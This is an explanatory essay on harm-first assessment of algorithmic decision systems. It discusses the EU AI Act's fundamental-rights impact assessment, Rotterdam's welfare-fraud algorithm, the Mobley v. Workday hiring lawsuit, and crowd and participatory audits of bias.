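The office should set its limits before it sees the results, when nobody has a reason to choose a convenient number. Suppose it allows at most five weeks of lost income per 100 blameless applicants in each group. Both groups exceed that limit, at 7.5 and 22.5 weeks, so the office must change its plan even though the false positive rates are equal. A limit for each group also prevents levelling down, because the office can't meet it by making group A wait longer.

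Remedies have to reach people in time, because back pay after ten weeks won't reverse an eviction. The office could give a named official the power to restore payments within two working days, and could cover the late fees its delays cause. It also needs to decide in advance who can switch the tool off.

*A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) describes work on a toolkit for complying with European AI law. The work drew on the scholar Sara Ahmed's argument that people who suffer harm shouldn't also be responsible for putting it right. Under this principle, if one person's complaint revealed a faulty rule in the benefits office, staff would look for everyone else the rule had affected and pay them without waiting for more complaints.

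Complaints alone are a weak measure. If two of the 45 people wrongly flagged in group B complain, the other 43 may be satisfied, or they may be afraid of the office or unable to get through, as most of the test callers to New York's helpline were. So the benefits office should also check its payment records every month, interview some of the people it flagged, and repeat the survey of people who haven't applied. To keep calculating the false positive rate, it would have to check a random sample of the claims it didn't flag, without affecting those applicants' payments.

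### The European Union's version

The EU's AI Act makes part of this procedure compulsory. Article 27 requires some deployers (organisations that use an AI system) to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment for uses the Act lists as high-risk, except critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the requirement covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer that screens job applicants, although New York's audit law could.

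The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains. It is less clear whether this covers a tool that only selects claims for investigation. The case for including the benefits office's tool would be stronger if a flag could stop payment.

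According to the amended text in *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-risk AI Systems*, the assessment must contain:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaint procedures

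The deployer must complete the assessment before it first uses the system, send the results to the national regulator, and update the information if it considers that something has changed. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or one by the system's provider. Article 27 lists affected people and harms before remedies, as a harm-first procedure should. But it doesn't require the deployer to consider alternatives, justify its metrics, or set a level of harm at which it would stop.

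The Act doesn't require the deployer to consult anyone affected, either. Recital 96, an explanatory passage, says only that deployers could involve stakeholders "where appropriate", and recitals don't create legal duties. The Spanish consumer federation CECU criticised the assessment's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025). *Proposing PaFRIA* responds to the lack of guidance with a participatory version of the assessment.

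These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Systems in use before the new date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. If the benefits office launched its tool in November 2027 and left the design unchanged, it could have until August 2030 to comply.

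The same regulation changed how the rights assessment relates to the data protection assessment that EU law already requires for risky uses of personal data. Under the 2024 text, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024), the rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection assessment. Deployers may now refer to sections of the data protection assessment or copy them into the new one. This avoids duplicated work, but a document about personal data may contain little about rent arrears or fear of applying.

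### Who set the objective

An assessment can identify every affected group and still accept the purpose its managers chose. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, propose adding four questions, which the benefits office might answer like this:

| Question | The benefits office's answer |
|---|---|
| Who defined the problem? | The finance department, which wanted fewer overpayments and considered no alternatives |
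| Who controls the system? | A vendor, whose contract doesn't allow independent testing |
| Who gets the benefits and who bears the errors? | The office saves 800 staff hours, while 105 wrongly flagged people spend ten hours each collecting documents |
| Who can contest the decision? | Applicants can appeal, but nobody outside the office can challenge the tool's purpose |

The third answer shows that the system shifts work from the office to applicants. The office saves 800 hours while applicants spend 1,050, and the office's accounts would leave out the applicants' time. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit should count such burdens as part of the system's performance. They also want contracts to let public bodies switch vendors or shut a system down without losing essential data. And they want affected communities to influence a system's objectives before it is in use.

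They argue that their first question would have exposed the use of cost in place of medical need, because it requires an organisation to name its proxy targets and defend them. That seems likely if a doctor or a patient reads the answer. But a company could also write that cost is a widely accepted measure of need, and a reviewer who knew little about health care might accept that. Their opinion article reports no trial of the four questions. They would add the questions to existing assessments and contracts instead of creating a new kind of audit.

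### When the form becomes a checklist

Each of these methods produces a document, and an organisation can complete it without learning anything, because an assessor can tick off types of harm as easily as fairness metrics. Hollanek and colleagues write that compliance experts often design checklists in language other departments can't follow, and that developers then skip or underestimate important decisions. Their remedy is another toolkit, but they intend it to support discussion, not to make ethical decisions look simple.

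Parts of the EU's approach increase this risk. The Act tells the European Commission's AI Office to produce a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool, to simplify compliance for deployers. Data protection assessments, which deployers may now reuse, are becoming more standardised too. *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (Liebermann, 2026) describes a draft form for these assessments with pre-defined fields. Standard forms do help regulators compare systems and prevent omissions, and a small council may have nobody who could design an assessment from scratch. Two human rights organisations have published a guide intended to make the EU requirements more than a formality (CADE, *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*).

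The benefits office could fill in the same form in two ways:

| Item | An answer that only fills the box | An answer someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Benefit claimants | Applicants with several employers, their children, and entitled people who haven't applied |
| Risk of harm | Incorrect flags | Loss of income after four weeks if an employer sends documents late |
| Human oversight | A caseworker reviews each case | A named official can restore payment within two working days |
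| If harm occurs | Applicants may complain online | The office stops withholding payments if losses exceed five weeks per 100 blameless applicants |

Both versions are complete, so a checklist audit would pass both. With the second, a regulator could call some of the people the office flagged and ask when their money arrived.

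## Evidence on assessments that start from harm

The evidence below comes from an experiment with paid participants, a journalistic investigation and an unfinished lawsuit. None of these is a fair test of harm-first assessment, which would have one team assess a system with a fairness toolkit and another assess the same system by starting from harm. Researchers would then follow real applicants for a year to see which team had predicted more of the harm, and whether the organisation had acted on either team's warnings.

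### What a crowd notices

Most bias audits examine decisions about jobs, loans or crime. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) instead studied everyday choices by AI agents, programs that shop, book travel or send messages for a user. They took activities from the American Time Use Survey, which classifies how Americans spend their days, and had the model GPT-5.4 write scenarios with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then played 20 invented people from each group, with groups defined by race, gender identity or political ideology.

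The researchers kept a scenario if the groups' choices differed significantly. They got 506 cases from 804 pairings of an activity with one of the three characteristics. When a scenario showed no clear gap, the model could write a new one, up to three times, so the 506 cases can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are. The groups came out in a similar order in over 90% of the 306 cases that the researchers re-ran on two other models, so the gaps were not specific to one model.

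Those 306 cases then went to 500 US adults, who saw them two at a time and chose which one more deserved a review for bias. They made 8,010 choices in all.

Participants gave higher priority to cases with higher stakes and to cases where every member of a group made the same choice. They mostly didn't rank cases as a metric would, by the gap between the highest and lowest groups' rates of choosing an option. Larger gaps got higher priority only in the cases about political ideology, where the correlation was weak (0.26).

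A 40-point gap can arise when 100% of group A and 60% of group B choose an option, or when 70% and 30% do. In the first case, the model has treated everyone in group A as interchangeable. At least one group was unanimous in nearly half the scenarios. In their written explanations, participants also favoured situations that affect many people. One chose a case about meals over one about childcare because "not everyone has children, everyone eats".

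This is modest evidence that people notice something that the size of a gap doesn't capture. But participants saw only the 506 cases that a metric had already identified, so the study can't show whether the crowd would have discovered a harm that the metric had missed. It also didn't compare the crowd's ranking with one by experts or by the groups portrayed.

It also revealed a weakness in the crowd's judgement, as some participants relied on stereotypes when judging gaps. In one scenario, female personas were more likely than male ones to sound an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women seem scared, and another thought it "definitely fits" how a woman would behave. Eight participants defended gaps by appealing to a stereotype, and seven rejected gaps because they contradicted one. One of the seven refused to believe that male personas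 had called caregivers more often than female personas, since women are "more attentive to children's needs".

We can't tell from these numbers how common such reactions are, because the researchers had only 451 usable explanations, from 88 people. But the numbers show how a crowd can give low priority to a harm that seems normal to it. Cases about gender identity got the lowest priority overall. In one, every non-binary persona made its own name tag instead of taking a printed one. That case ranked 276th of 306.

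The study ended with the ranking, so it doesn't show whether a developer would have fixed anything. Alexander and colleagues mention that companies improved their face-analysis software after an earlier audit publicly named them. But that audit succeeded by publishing disparities between groups, so it is better evidence for the value of publicity than for the value of starting from harm.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score

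From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used an algorithm to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of breaking the rules. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. Some had to send in documents, and others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

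Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years getting access to the system. The city handed over the code and the trained model but refused to release the training data. It then accidentally disclosed most of that data in a file of charts. The data did not include the outcomes of past investigations, so the reporters could calculate who was likely to be flagged but not who was likely to be flagged wrongly.

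The reporters used two kinds of test. One compared how often the model flagged different groups in the data. The other isolated a single characteristic. To test the effect of sex, for example, they made two copies of every record, identical except that one was marked male and the other female, and scored both.

The model had 315 inputs, which form 49,455 possible pairs and more than 5 million possible sets of three, so the reporters couldn't test every combination. They had interviewed more than a dozen people who had been through fraud investigations, and they used what they learned to build profiles such as a mother with money problems and a migrant worker in shared housing. The table gives results from the tests in which they changed people's characteristics.

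| Comparison | How many times as likely to be flagged |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 |
| People with poor Dutch and people with good Dutch | about 2.2 |
| Mothers with money problems and men with the opposite characteristics | almost 3 |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | more than 5 |

An auditor who checked only sex would have found a ratio of 1.25 and missed the result in the last row. The interviews helped the reporters decide where to look, but they only partly explain the findings. The profiles also drew on characteristics that the reporters already knew would raise the score, which makes a large ratio more likely. The language result came from testing every input, which doesn't require interviews. Some of the altered records may also combine traits that rarely occur together, such as a 60-year-old with a small child.

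The city's own code included a script, which the city never used, to test whether the model over-selected people by sex, age, district or relationship status. The script would probably have caught the heavy weight on youth, since age was the model's most important input, but it would have missed language, money problems and combinations of characteristics.

Rotterdam also told Lighthouse Reports that similar internal tests had later uncovered bias, that it had changed the model's inputs four times, and that it suspended the system in 2021 because it couldn't remove the bias. By the city's account, then, its own measurements led it to stop using the system. The reporters didn't receive the model until after the suspension, so their work can't have caused it. Thousands of people had faced investigation by then. A simple comparison of selection rates in 2017 might have spared some of them, but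 a harm-first assessment without measurement would have helped them no more than the unused script did.

The system was hard to justify even without a gap between groups. In a random sample, the city found that about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, deliberately or not. Its internal evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If accuracy here means the share of flags that were right, about 32% of flagged people had broken a rule, so around 680 of every 1,000 people investigated had not.

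### A rejected applicant's lawsuit

*Mobley v. Workday* is an inquiry that began with a person who believed that a system had hurt him. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring tools, and that all of them turned him down. Some rejections came within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026), which relays a Reuters report.

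Mobley's main claim is that Workday's tools have a disparate impact by race, age and disability. New York's compulsory audits don't cover age or disability, so an employer could publish perfect ratios there even if its tools had a disparate impact on either basis. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers control whom they reject.

The court has so far ruled on who may sue and on what grounds, not on whether the tools discriminate. The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let the disparate-impact claims continue. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court also found that Workday was not an "employment agency", but could plausibly count as an agent of the employers. An agent can be liable if employers have delegated rejecting candidates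 to it.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join the age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) reasons that they all share the question of whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over 40. At that stage Mobley needed only plausible allegations, not proof.

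Workday later argued that federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, and cited two appeals courts that had agreed, HR Dive reported. Lin allowed the claims anyway and in July 2026 refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes Lin's earlier rulings, from June. She let claims under California law proceed, along with one plaintiff's claim that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

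On 29 May 2026, in the decision that matters most for fairness testing, a magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs' request for the data from Workday's own bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, which made it subject to attorney-client privilege (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The court also held that Workday need not produce its customers' applicant records because, under its contracts, the customers own them (CDF Labor Law, 2026). A company whose lawyers select the data for its bias tests can therefore withhold that data from people who believe the software harmed them.

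In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings, which make three arguments relevant here:

- For most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that an AI feature scored them at all.
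- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained doesn't record it.
- The plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it sounds. Suppose employers with the feature interview 10% of younger applicants and 5% of older ones, while employers without it interview 10% of both. Rejected older applicants would tell similar stories about both kinds of employer, even though the feature had halved their chances of an interview. Detecting the difference would require comparing interview rates by age at the two kinds of employer. For the same reason, the plaintiffs can't prove from their stories of rejection that the software was the cause.

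Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has ruled on whether the tools discriminate. The lawsuit has raised questions about age and disability that a standard audit would have skipped, and it has established that a software vendor may have to answer them. The court can't resolve them without the kind of group-by-group figures that fairness metrics provide.

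### What the public wants

Any assessment that asks people what counts as harm also has to deal with disagreement about fairness. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 US adults. Half read about an algorithm that helps employers choose whom to interview, and the rest read about one that helps courts decide whom to release on bail. Some participants read that the algorithm treated everyone equally regardless of group. Others read that it favoured historically marginalised groups (an "affirmative" algorithm) or historically privileged ones when comparing similar people. A control group read nothing about how the algorithm treated different groups.

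On average, participants rated equal treatment above both kinds of favouritism, and their political views made no difference to how they rated it. For hiring, liberals rated the affirmative version about as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it about as badly as an algorithm that favoured the privileged. For bail, political views had no clear effect on ratings of the affirmative version, but White participants rated it lower than other participants did. Telling people beforehand about past discrimination didn't detectably change their opinions.

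Amsterdam could have learned from these results that a correction by nationality could divide residents, even if it worked. But the results don't establish which metric is right. In the survey, equal treatment meant that similar people had the same chance of a favourable decision. Lima and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people preferred bail algorithms with equal false positive rates. A court often can't provide both, because applying the same risk threshold to groups with different distributions of risk usually produces different false positive rates, a problem called inframarginality.

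The survey also asked people to name historically marginalised groups in their country. More than 80% mentioned racial minorities. The only other categories that more than 10% mentioned were women or men, people on low incomes, and LGBTQ+ people. No more than 10% mentioned older people or disabled people, who are central to the Workday case. An assessor who asked a general panel which groups to worry about might not hear of them. The participants were American volunteers from an online research site judging an imaginary algorithm, so people subject to a real one might answer differently.

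### Cost

Interviews, panels and follow-up take longer than running a toolkit. Rotterdam's investigators needed nearly two years, and a small council may not have the staff for even a tenth of that. But the investigators spent most of that time getting access, which an organisation assessing its own system already has. The crowd audit paid its 500 participants $1,500 in total, and the price of generating more scenarios kept it from growing. An office could begin with a dozen interviews and do more only if they reveal a serious problem.

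Even a cheap assessment can waste money if nobody uses it. None of these studies measured the cost per harm prevented, so the claim that harm-first work pays for itself is still a guess.

### Unrepresentative participants

The crowd audit's participants were more educated than the US public, and about twice as many called themselves liberal as conservative. People who join a lawsuit are even less typical, since they have a grievance and may win money. Critics can fairly ask why such people should decide what an audit examines.

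Whether participants need to be representative depends on what they are asked to do. One cleaner, even an untypical one, can tell a benefits office about late payslips, because staff can check the records to see how many others have the same problem. But representativeness matters a great deal if the office asks people to vote on which harms to ignore.

A representative sample wouldn't solve that problem either. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about five members in a crowd of 500, and if the other 495 found a stereotype of that group believable, they could outvote the five. Alexander and colleagues therefore recommend deliberately including the communities that a case portrays and recording dissent alongside the ranking. They use a crowd's ranking to decide what to investigate, not to settle what is harmful.

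### Consultation without power

An organisation can consult the people affected and then go ahead despite their objections, as Amsterdam did with its Participation Council. Such consultation may even create false assurance, because managers can say that they asked the people affected. It also takes up participants' time while improving the organisation's reputation.

Advocates of participation can answer that this is a reason to give people more power, such as the right to delay a launch until the organisation has responded in public. That seems right, but giving participants more power makes the problem of representation worse. Fifteen people with a veto could block a system that thousands of other claimants would welcome. A right to delay is easier to defend than a veto because elected officials still make the final decision and have to explain it.

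A court has more power than any panel, since it can order a company to pay compensation or change its practices. But the Workday case shows that using this power can take a long time, and that the relevant data may remain unavailable even in court.

### Results that cannot be compared

Two panels may list different harms for the same software, whereas an impact ratio means the same thing from one city to another. In the crowd audit, people who saw the same pair of cases chose the same one only 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A regulator could hardly rank employers by such judgements, and a company that disliked one panel's answer could convene another panel.

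Combining many judgements helps somewhat. Across the whole crowd, 70 of the 306 cases stood out as higher or lower priority, compared with about 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random. But no second crowd has repeated the ranking, so its stability is uncertain.

A more practical answer is to separate finding a harm from tracking it. Once claimants have told a benefits office that late payments left them unable to pay rent, the office can count weeks of lost income the same way each year, and another city can copy the measure. The regulator could require a few common metrics from every office and let each office add its own. The added metrics would still differ, but the regulator could compare offices on the common ones and ask any office that had added none whom it had consulted about harms.
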